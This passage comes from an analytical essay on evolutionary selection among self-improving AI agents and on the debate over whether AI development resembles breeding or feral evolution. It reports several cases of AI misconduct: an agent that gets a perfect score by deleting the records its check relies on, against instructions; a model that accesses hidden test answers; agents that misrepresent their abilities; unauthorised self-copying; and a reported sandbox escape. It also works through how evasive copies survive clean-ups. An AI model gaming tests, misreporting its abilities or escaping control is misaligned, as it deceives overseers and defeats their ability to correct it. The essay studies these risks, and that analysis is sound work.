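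This is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. For the lineage that starts with fitness 3, it is 3^(1/2) ≈ 1.73 after two generations and 3^(1/10) ≈ 1.12 after ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of generations grows. For the other lineage it is always 2.

The exponent uses an ordinary average within each generation and a geometric average across generations. If half of a lineage's programs have fitness 4 and the other half have fitness 0, the average is 2 and the lineage doubles. But if the whole lineage has fitness 4 in one generation and 0 in the next, it goes extinct. A lineage that alternates between 4 and 0.5 has an ordinary average of 2.25 but grows by only √(4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.41 per generation, so it is eventually outgrown by one that always has fitness 2. The limit that defines the exponent may not exist, since a lineage can go through good and bad periods that each last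 far longer than everything before them. In that case, Harris uses upper and lower versions of the exponent.

A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. A lineage whose exponent falls below that of the whole population eventually shrinks to a negligible share. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has fitness 1, and every program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor, with fitness changing by ½ in the first step, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on. If the first step is down, later descendants can only approach fitness 1, while descendants of the better sibling can approach 2. Later gains can't make up for a step down, so every lineage that ever takes one eventually dies out.

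### Whether a score predicts the descendants' scores

Developers cannot observe the distant future of a lineage, so the systems they have built mostly choose parents by their current scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested how well this works. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, the earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and their own system. For each agent in the finished family trees, they found the best average score that any of its descendants had reached. They then calculated how closely this score correlated with the measure each system uses to choose parents. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure tracked the descendants' best scores perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

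| System | Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The lineage's record | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation between 0.27 and 0.44 means an agent's own score accounts for only about 8–20% of the variation in its descendants' best scores. The table's figures give more weight to agents that had taken more tests. Without this weighting, the lineage record has a smaller lead on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its lead on Polyglot grows.

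The method may account for part of the weak correlation. Every ancestor of a run's best agent gets credit for that agent's score, however low its own. These ancestors always include the first agent, from which all the others descend, and early agents usually score low. Noise also weakens the correlation. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on 60 of them will typically be off by about 6 points, which is a large error when the whole run raises scores by only 10 to 17 points. The result is still good evidence that a single score is a poor basis for choosing parents, but weaker evidence that skill at coding and skill at self-modification differ.

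The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley called such a group a clade. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 33 and 37. The lineage's record is 90 out of 180, or 50%. Another agent solves 30 of 60, but its children solve only 24 and 21, for a record of 75 out of 180, or about 42%. The second agent has the better score of its own, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose the first as a parent. The choice is partly random, so that lineages with few test results still get a chance. The record covers past tests, so it is only a rough substitute for the lineage exponent, and for an agent without children it is just the agent's own score.

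Wang and colleagues started all three systems from the same agent and allowed each of them 800 task evaluations. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 40% to 56.7% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% with the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% with SICA, which ran into repeated errors before using all its evaluations. The gap between the two Gödel machines is two tasks out of 60. They differed more clearly in computing time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, partly because the former ran evaluations in parallel more efficiently.

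They also ran a larger search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then tested the best agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the agent the search started from and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent using the same language model. The lead over the human-designed agent is a single task, but at least some of the improvement over the starting agent carried over to the new tasks.

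### When fitness rises and when it does not

Average fitness does not have to rise in Harris's model. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is always less fit than its designer, the selector has no alternative to choose and fitness can fall to zero.

Even in biology, the type with the highest fitness does not always win. Mutations carry many offspring of a type on a narrow peak in the fitness landscape off that peak, while the offspring of a type on a broad peak mostly remain fit. In Harris's version of this model, a peak's long-run growth factor is its height times a penalty that depends on the size of mutations relative to the peak's width. With two traits, the penalty is 0.38 when mutations are as wide as the peak and 0.90 when they are a tenth as wide. A narrow peak of height 2 therefore has a growth factor of 2 × 0.38 ≈ 0.76, compared with 0.90 for a broad peak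 of height 1, so the type on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. By the same reasoning, a program that reliably designs decent successors may do better in the long run than a more capable program whose designs usually fail.

Harris proves that fitness does rise to its maximum if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of designing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce further locked copies. Under these conditions, average fitness approaches the highest value that the first program's descendants can reach, and almost the whole population ends up close to that value.

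To see why, suppose that the limit is 2 and each copy of an unlocked program has a 10% chance of being locked. An unlocked program can at most double, and a tenth of its offspring are locked, so the unlocked population grows by a factor of at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per generation. Once a program with fitness 1.9 appears, its locked copies grow by a factor of 1.9 per generation, so they outgrow the unlocked programs and every locked line with lower fitness. If a fitter program appears later, its locked copies will outgrow those with fitness 1.9.

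The guarantee covers only the highest value that the first program's descendants can reach, which depends on what they design and may be far below what other programs could achieve. The theorem gives no time limit for reaching it. In the long run almost the entire population consists of locked copies, which design nothing new. The guarantee therefore comes from adding something much like a breeder's pure line to a system of programs that design their successors. It also fails if fitness has no upper limit, because new programs can then keep appearing that are fit enough for their offspring to outnumber all the accumulated copies, even if most of those offspring are useless.

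Harris also considers a weaker condition, in which every program has a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only a low minimum for long-run growth. With a 10% chance and a limit of 2, the minimum is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

A developer could meet the condition on limits fairly easily, for example by tying resources to a benchmark score that can't exceed 100%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's permanent archive also protects past gains in somewhat the same way as locked copies. But high fitness is valuable only if it tracks what people want. And if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the system wouldn't be safe even if almost all the other programs were close to maximum fitness.

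### Selection for deception

Harris next supposes that a program's fitness has two sources, its real usefulness and its success at misleading the people who assess it:

fitness = contribution from usefulness + contribution from deception.

Deception here means anything that improves the evaluators' opinion of a program without making the program more useful, whether or not any intention is involved. Suppose that usefulness can contribute up to 5 to fitness and deception up to 2, and that some programs can come close to both limits at once. With locked copies, average fitness approaches 7, which is possible only if selection pushes the average contributions of both usefulness and deception toward their limits.

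In this result, programs can maximise both usefulness and deception, so deception doesn't make them less useful. A trade-off between the two would be worse for people. If the best available programs offered either 5 from usefulness and 0 from deception, or 4 from usefulness and 2 from deception, selection would favour the second kind because its total is 6 rather than 5. Evaluators would end up with programs that were more deceptive and less useful.

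The GPT-4o update fits this pattern, although it involved gradient training rather than selection, because users' clicks probably rewarded flattery as well as help. Harris tentatively concludes that basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, may be safer than basing it on human judgment. He concedes that systems could still engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways their designers did not intend.

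### How automatic tests are exploited

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, sometimes wrote that it had used a tool and reported the results when it had not used the tool. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to breed agents without this fault. They gave each agent three programming tasks and scored it automatically from 0 to 2, with higher scores for fewer invented results.

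One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the problem somewhat. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it did so without solving the problem, by removing the records that the automatic check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. It therefore scored higher than the agent that had made real progress, and the developers found out by looking at what had changed. They had already hidden the checking code from the agents because exploits were more frequent when agents could see it, but this agent defeated the check without seeing the code.

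METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found a much larger effect in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. On METR's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model tested before it. In some attempts it accessed information about hidden tests or expected answers.

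| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, even though every row is for the same model. METR was measuring a finished model, not breeding new ones, so its results don't show selection spreading an exploit, which did happen in the database-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues checked. But if a score like this were used to choose which models to build on, how cheating was treated could matter more than a real improvement in ability. METR also says the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the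 post before publication, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

Neither case contradicts Harris's advice, because he claims only that an automatic criterion removes the selection for deceiving human evaluators. In practice, though, such a criterion protects against deception less than it seems to, since people rely on the scores. The agent with the perfect 2.0 had not deceived anyone directly, but a developer who saw only its score would have believed that it no longer invented results.

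Developers could let an automatic test do the selecting and have people inspect the winners. The side experiment suggests this is worth doing, since inspection revealed what the score had missed. But if the inspectors' verdict decides which variants continue, fitness again depends on human judgment, and a variant whose faults the inspectors miss will have more descendants than one whose faults they notice. METR has a similar worry about training. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

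### What the model leaves out

Harris describes his model as extremely simplified. The programs don't communicate, form coalitions, respond to how people behave, or change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Some existing systems depart from that last assumption. A hyperagent can access the whole archive of earlier agents and their results when it proposes a change, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* compares how agents from different lineages handled the same task. Such a parent's designs depend on which other agents exist, so no fixed Q can describe them.

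The tree also rules out recombination, such as merging code from different programs or reusing parts of earlier ones. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* describes a system, Group-Evolving Agents, that does combine different branches. The theory's rule that a descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's assumes that each descendant inherits from only one lineage. An agent that takes a good editing tool from another lineage may have better prospects than its parent had, and it becomes unclear which lineage its successors belong to.

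Harris's equations also track average amounts, as if the population were infinitely large. In a run of 80 agents, a promising program can easily be lost because the software happens never to pick it as a parent, or because it scores badly by chance on a short test.

The model assumes that people control the fitness function and that it stays fixed. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, also described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, loosens this assumption. It uses an AI reviewer to judge each task before the full benchmark test. The benchmark stays fixed, but the reviewer, which is part of the selector, evolves together with the coding agents it judges.

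## Whether AI development resembles breeding or natural selection

Harris's model assumes that people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Researchers disagree about how far this is true of the AI industry, where companies compete for customers, and about whether it will stay true. AI development resembles breeding if people have this control, because the traits that spread are the ones they select for. If they lose it, development resembles natural selection, which favours any trait that helps a lineage spread.

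### Hendrycks on competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known argument that human selectors will offer little protection. He accepts that people build and oversee AI systems, but he thinks competition will largely dictate which ones they keep. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

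He illustrates this with a hypothetical story. One company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it does better whenever undetected lawbreaking is profitable, and other companies copy it. As months pass without a visible mistake, companies remove human checks to save money. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people lose influence over what those successors are like.

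Nobody in the story wants a selfish AI. Selection can also act on the companies, so that careful ones fall behind without anyone deciding to be less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies start at the same size, and the careful one grows by 10% a year and the other by 30%. After ten years the less careful company is (1.3/1.1)¹⁰ ≈ 5.3 times as large. Hendrycks adds that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and AI generations could be very short.

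The argument is more convincing about why good intentions at one company may not be enough than about why the winners would be selfish. The premise of selfishness comes mostly from animals and plants, which reproduce by their own efforts, whereas an AI model spreads because people copy it or pay to use it.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, which Hendrycks relies on, but deny that it must therefore produce selfish agents. Very different processes meet those conditions, some only barely.

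To show this, they use Godfrey-Smith's later book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. It compares populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on luck. Paradigm cases have plentiful variation, reliable copying and a fairly smooth landscape. Marginal cases lack one or more of these. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but have no source of new variation, and empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

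Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is some way from a typical case of Darwinian evolution. Designers can foresee some of the effects of a change, so they can make large leaps where evolution usually takes small steps. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. The table makes these comparisons for both commercial models and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and also shows who controls reproduction.

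| | Paradigm case in nature | Darwin Gödel Machine | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Edits aimed at an observed failure | Deliberate changes by engineers and AI models |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Usually one feature at a time | From small adjustments to new designs |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From one parent | From earlier models and rivals' ideas |
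| Control of reproduction | Nobody | Software, under rules people wrote | Companies, and users of downloadable models |

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that improve themselves. A system that understood its own design could plan a very different successor and build it in one step. That successor would not have gone through thousands of rounds of blind selection, so selection would not have made it selfish.

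An AI system planned by another system could still be dangerous, because its traits would depend on the system that planned it. Godfrey-Smith's graded account shows how much of a result selection explains, but not which traits selection favours. For example, a breeder with complete control could breed for aggression. In his 2007 article, Godfrey-Smith saw no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. His dimensions therefore mainly help Boudry and Friederich show that we can't infer selfishness just from the fact that AI systems vary, get copied and differ in success. Their positive case depends on who controls reproduction.

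### Domesticated and feral

In biology, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, as Boudry explains in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised. An animal that escapes and regains control of its own reproduction is feral. Dogs are mostly gentle with people because breeders did not let those that attacked people reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think developers, customers and regulators similarly select for obedient and helpful AI systems.

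A domesticated animal or AI can still be dangerous. Some people bred pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals, and a company could likewise produce an AI that harms people because the harm is profitable. Boudry and Friederich claim that such harm comes from what the selectors want, so it gives no reason to expect a drive for dominance that nobody selected for. They also agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive, they could pose a grave danger.

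*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication often makes organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet many have successfully returned to it. A reader of one of Boudry's essays said that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them and are still more likely to lick a person than bite. A feral AI might likewise start out docile, which would offer some protection at first. But once people no longer controlled its reproduction, nothing would keep selecting for docility.

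### Breeding cattle for milk and AI for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. They define evolvable AI as AI whose parts, ways of learning or conditions of use can change through Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and control erodes.

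Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives Tierra, a computer world, as one example of an ecosystem. Programs in Tierra copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations. Nobody sets a goal, and parasites appear that exploit the other programs. Tierra was confined to a sandbox, but it shows that cheating can evolve among very simple programs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even the breeder scenario may not last. A breeder who selects cows for milk does not make them better at escaping the farm. According to the caption of one of their figures, in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal and plant breeders selected traits that did not affect the breeders' ability to control reproduction. Developers, by contrast, will probably select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that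 enables human control".

Breeders selected for tameness, which affects control, as well as for traits such as milk yield. Cattle breeders could have both because giving more milk doesn't make a cow better at escaping. In contrast, finding faults in software and predicting what people will do can raise an AI's benchmark score, and both abilities would also help it evade control.

Boudry responds with the example of chess computers, which people have selected for playing strength for decades and which now far surpass the best human players without having become any harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The example is good evidence that greater skill doesn't by itself produce ambition. It is weaker evidence about whether skill makes control harder, because a chess program's skill is useless outside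 chess. Müller and colleagues are mainly worried about what a more capable system could do, while Boudry is mainly concerned with what it would be inclined to do. A system could become able to escape without becoming inclined to, but its developers would then depend entirely on having got its inclinations right.

### The July exchange in *PNAS*

Quillette published a version of Boudry's essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and *PNAS* published a shorter one in July as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought that the paper overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argued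 that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a technology but not the harm of going without it. He blames the principle for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. He allows that the case for the principle is stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

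They also argued over the April paper's question of whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry pointed out that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild hosts for a very long time, while people have always controlled AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that the routes by which such diseases arise were known beforehand and that stricter regulation could have constrained them.

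Boudry is closer to Müller and colleagues on policy than this suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues want centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction, which would also affect ordinary models that anyone can download and copy.

### Who controls copying

Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in April that this looks more like ecology than breeding, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replied that selection by many people is still breeding. Many people shaped dogs and medieval crops, often unconsciously, and their different tastes produced many kinds of dog instead of one.

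Boudry is right that decentralised choice isn't blind. But a ban or a safety test works only if everyone who can copy a model obeys it, so many breeders make control harder even if most of them want docile AI. The variety of dogs is only partly reassuring, since a single dangerous variety could cause serious harm.

In their *PNAS* reply, Müller and colleagues cite more direct evidence about copying. In a 2025 experiment, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In a 2026 experiment, models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

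Copying alone does not make a population of AI models Darwinian, because exact copies add no variation. Such a population would be like the computer viruses that Boudry and Friederich call marginal. It would start to evolve if the copies could also rewrite their own instructions or code and some versions then spread faster than others.

Attempts to remove such a population could make it harder to remove, just as antibiotics lead to resistant bacteria. Suppose that one copy in a million can evade a clean-up that destroys 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and that both kinds of survivor then multiply equally fast. Each clean-up multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by 0.5/0.01 = 50. After four clean-ups, the ratio has grown by a factor of 50⁴ = 6.25 million, and evasive copies outnumber ordinary ones by about six to one.

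Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eliminate but expects an arms race that neither side wins for good. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that humans are an exception because they drove several large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AIs would face well-behaved AIs, not just slow and unsuspecting victims. The calculation assumes that the clean-up never changes, so it doesn't refute him. But the record of computer viruses only covers programs that cannot think up new methods of attack.

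### Whether the market leaves the selector free

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry share some of Hendrycks's worry about competition. They argue that selection acts at several stages, so a company may select for docility and a platform may later select for whatever keeps users engaged. Boudry thinks this is still breeding, and compares it to tobacco companies deliberately designing cigarettes to be addictive. He also cites an argument that competition between AI companies has pushed them to align their models better with what people want.

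Competition can favour safety when customers notice failures, as when an airline whose planes crash loses passengers. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, and argue that even ruthless market competition is not the same as blind selection. The effect of competition is less clear when buyers can't tell a good product from a bad one.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty AI agents answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each agent. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. If an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five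 most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the payment rules.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, errors were free but each token of output cost one unit. The average agent there initially used 309 tokens per problem, which meant losing 209 units a round and going bankrupt in the fifth. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the software replaced two agents at random each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

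| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The market that charged for tokens made the agents much less accurate, although its rules did not penalise accuracy. Agents that worked through a problem step by step used more tokens and were right more often, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. This resembles what Darwin called correlation of growth, in which selection on one trait also changes others. By the last round, some prompts included an instruction that silence was mandatory. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

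In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, though with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts may therefore account for about half of the 57-point gain in the market that punished errors. It can't explain why accuracy collapsed in the other market.

This gives Hendrycks some support, because a harmful trait spread without anyone choosing it. But Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the market's rules, as they acknowledge when they compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm. Boudry could therefore fairly call the experiment careless breeding. The agents also became useless rather than selfish, and a real customer who checked their answers would have stopped paying for them. The experiment is best read as evidence that people who pay for one trait can get another they did not want, especially when they don't check the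 results.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). This closely resembles a breeder refusing to breed from a strong but unmanageable dog.

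Developers therefore still have some choice under competition. Hendrycks's argument could still hold, because it is about which companies and models will predominate after many such choices. Suppose that a company has four candidates that score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on ability and stay within their limits in 99%, 98%, 95% and 80% of tests. A company that insists on at least 95% has to release the candidate that scores 80 instead of the one that scores 90. If a rival releases a model that scores 90 and customers prefer it, the careful company loses business. We can't tell from one withdrawal how often companies will accept such losses, or for how long.

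Withdrawing a model is also less final than not breeding from a dog. A company can still use a withdrawn model internally, or reuse its code and training methods in the next one. We can't tell whether the lineage has ended without knowing what the next model inherited.

### Whether a selected system can deceive its selector

A rule like the 95% requirement works only if the tests measure the right thing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems already show enough skill at deception to undermine people's ability to tell which are safe. Boudry thinks this misreads the evidence. He argues that language models learn from human text, so a model will produce scheming text if a scenario calls for a scheming AI, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In biology, he says, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but a deployed language model's future copies do not depend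 on how well it deceives anyone.

That may be true of a chatbot in a single conversation, but not of every system under selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's reproduction depends on its score, and one agent earned a perfect score by removing the records the check relied on. Harris's result on deception also requires no intention, only a selector who can be misled. Pilgrim and colleagues describe another experiment, by Ying and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts, but this happened through each agent's own revisions rather than selection in a population.

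Boudry's better argument is that deceptive models usually lose their place because companies retrain them. This holds only to the extent that companies detect the deception. If 10 of 100 variants are deceptive and tests catch 8, rejecting those 8 leaves 2 deceptive variants among 92, or about 2% instead of 10%. That is a real success for domestication, but the tests cannot catch the remaining two, so repeating the same tests will not remove them.

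Even without deception, testing can miss a dangerous fault. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 tests will reveal nothing, yet a million uses would produce about 100 failures. Boudry concedes the risk but points out that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by their appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. However, a breeder's mistake affects one dog and perhaps its puppies, whereas a misjudged model has the same fault in every copy from the day of release.

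A reader commenting on Boudry's essay objected that this point was out of date. According to the reader, a system of agents running on OpenAI models had recently escaped an isolated sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and working over a weekend without human intervention. The reader thought this had erased the distinction between domesticated and feral.

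That goes too far, because nothing in the reader's account suggests that the agents left altered descendants that kept spreading outside their developer's control. But such an attack raises a different problem for the comparison with breeding. Unlike a dog, a system that can break out of a sandbox might also reach the records its developer uses to judge it. If the developer used those records to choose which models to build on, the system could influence its own selection while people still formally controlled every copy.

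### Thresholds for an evolving system

Labels such as "breeder" and "ecosystem" give a regulator little to check. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, made this objection in *PNAS* eight days after the authors' reply to Boudry. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model, for five properties:

1. It can replicate or start new instances by itself.
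2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has ways to vary, such as rewriting, merging or further training.
4. Something selects among the versions, such as a benchmark, user engagement or success in the market.
5. It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or a robot.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, like a breeder's pedigree book, showing where each version's prompts, tools and training came from. Release would depend on conditions such as no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, no unsupervised self-deployment, and shutdown tests specified in advance.

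The list separates properties that the argument about breeding tends to conflate. A model that copies itself exactly has the first property but not the third. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the first four, since its software starts each new agent without a person's help, yet people still set its test and control its archive. The five properties can therefore show that a system evolves, but not who controls it. The release conditions better distinguish breeding from an ecosystem, because they forbid a system from obtaining computers or deploying itself.

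Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but the conditions they list include no numbers. If an agent shut down correctly in all of 300 independent tests, its developer could be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under the test conditions. Someone would still have to decide whether 1% is acceptable for an agent that runs a million times a day. Setting the threshold before the tests would let outsiders check whether a company had kept to its own standard, and would make it harder for the company to lower that standard when a rival was about to release something better.

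## Who deserves credit when people choose and AI designs

A company can choose which of its AI systems continue without having designed any of them. Pigeon breeders also select animals they didn't design, and they receive the prizes at pigeon shows. But unlike pigeons, some AI systems design their successors, so it is less obvious who deserves the credit.

Credit is hard to assign partly because the word has several meanings. It can mean causal contribution, the difference that someone or something made to the result. It can mean authorship, which determines who may sign a work and who has to answer for it. It can also mean praise for skill or effort.

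One kind of credit often comes without the others. Random mutation contributed to Arnold's subtilisin, but we don't consider it an author or admire it. A foundation that funds a laboratory may make a discovery possible, and we thank it without calling it the discoverer. A chemist who carefully screens 4,000 colonies and finds nothing deserves praise for the effort but has no discovery to claim. If we knew exactly who supplied the parts of an improvement, who accumulated them and who set their direction, we would know who contributed causally, but not who deserves authorship, thanks or praise.

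### Dennett on who beat Kasparov

In his 2000 address to the American Philosophical Association, *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what is left of authorship if Darwin was right. Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, had complained in 1868 that the theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in place of "Absolute Wisdom" as the maker of living things. Dennett accepted the description and extended it to human creativity. He argued that design always takes extensive search, but that mindless steps can do the searching if something keeps, copies and reuses the successes. He used the word "crane" for a product of earlier search that speeds up later search, and he considered a mind to be a crane made of other cranes. He thought there were no "skyhooks", meaning miraculous sources of design with no such history.

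Dennett tested the idea with a story in which Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which sits up and writes a play, *Spamlet*. Dennett said we have to look inside the creature to decide who the author is. If the whole text was already in its memory, Frankenstein wrote the play and the creature is a fancy word processor. If the creature only corrected the spelling, its contribution is real but tiny. Once it starts replacing badly chosen words, it begins to do an author's work. At the other extreme, Frankenstein gives it a lifetime of artificial memories and an urge to write. Most of the design work then happens inside the creature, which tries out ideas, throws most of them away and revises the rest, and Frankenstein cannot foresee the result.

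Dennett thought real machines had already come close to this. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Dennett credited the win to Deep Blue rather than to Murray Campbell or anyone else on IBM's team, because none of them could have beaten Kasparov themselves. He took the same view of EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that writes music in the style of Bach or Mozart better than Cope could.

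One objection is that Deep Blue's designers gave it much of its chess knowledge. Dennett replied that players, coaches and books had given Kasparov a great deal too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an author must owe nothing to others, since no human author would qualify. Dennett ended his address by thanking 23 "co-authors", including Darwin, Shakespeare and Anonymous.

His argument from inability is weaker. Arnold couldn't have designed her enzymes either, yet we give her credit for them. The argument works for Deep Blue because nobody at IBM picked its moves during a game. If the computer had instead offered ten moves each turn and a person had chosen one, a poor player could have lost the game and a grandmaster might have improved the play, so we would want to know who was choosing. If Cope had asked EMI for a thousand pieces and released only the most beautiful, he would deserve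 some credit for his judgment. In a human-curated loop, somebody always does the choosing, either directly or through a test.

Prospect's *The next move* took nearly the opposite view of the match. It argued that people called Deep Blue brilliant out of superstition, and that the machine deserved such words no more than "a storm cloud or a chainsaw". This conflicts with Dennett's view less than it seems to, because he was mainly arguing about who did the design work, and a machine could find every winning move without deserving admiration. Dennett would not have accepted that compromise, though. He pointed out that Kasparov's neurons know nothing about chess, so if mindless parts rule out admiration for the computer, they also rule it out for Kasparov.

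Dennett also denied that there is a natural line between an author and a helper. People have long had working rules for telling a painting by Rubens from one by his studio or his students, and he thought we could make such rules for machines. If he is right, there is no further fact about who "really" wrote an evolved program once we know who did what. We still need reasons to prefer one rule to another.

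### The case for whoever set the goal and judged the results

The best reason to credit the people is that an edit is an improvement only by some standard. A change that makes a coding agent slower and more careful can raise its score on one test and lower it on another. People who write a good test therefore decide what counts as progress, which can be difficult. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve spent months finding out what to reward. When Gideoni and colleagues reworded one mathematical problem, every search method gained far more than it had with the original wording.

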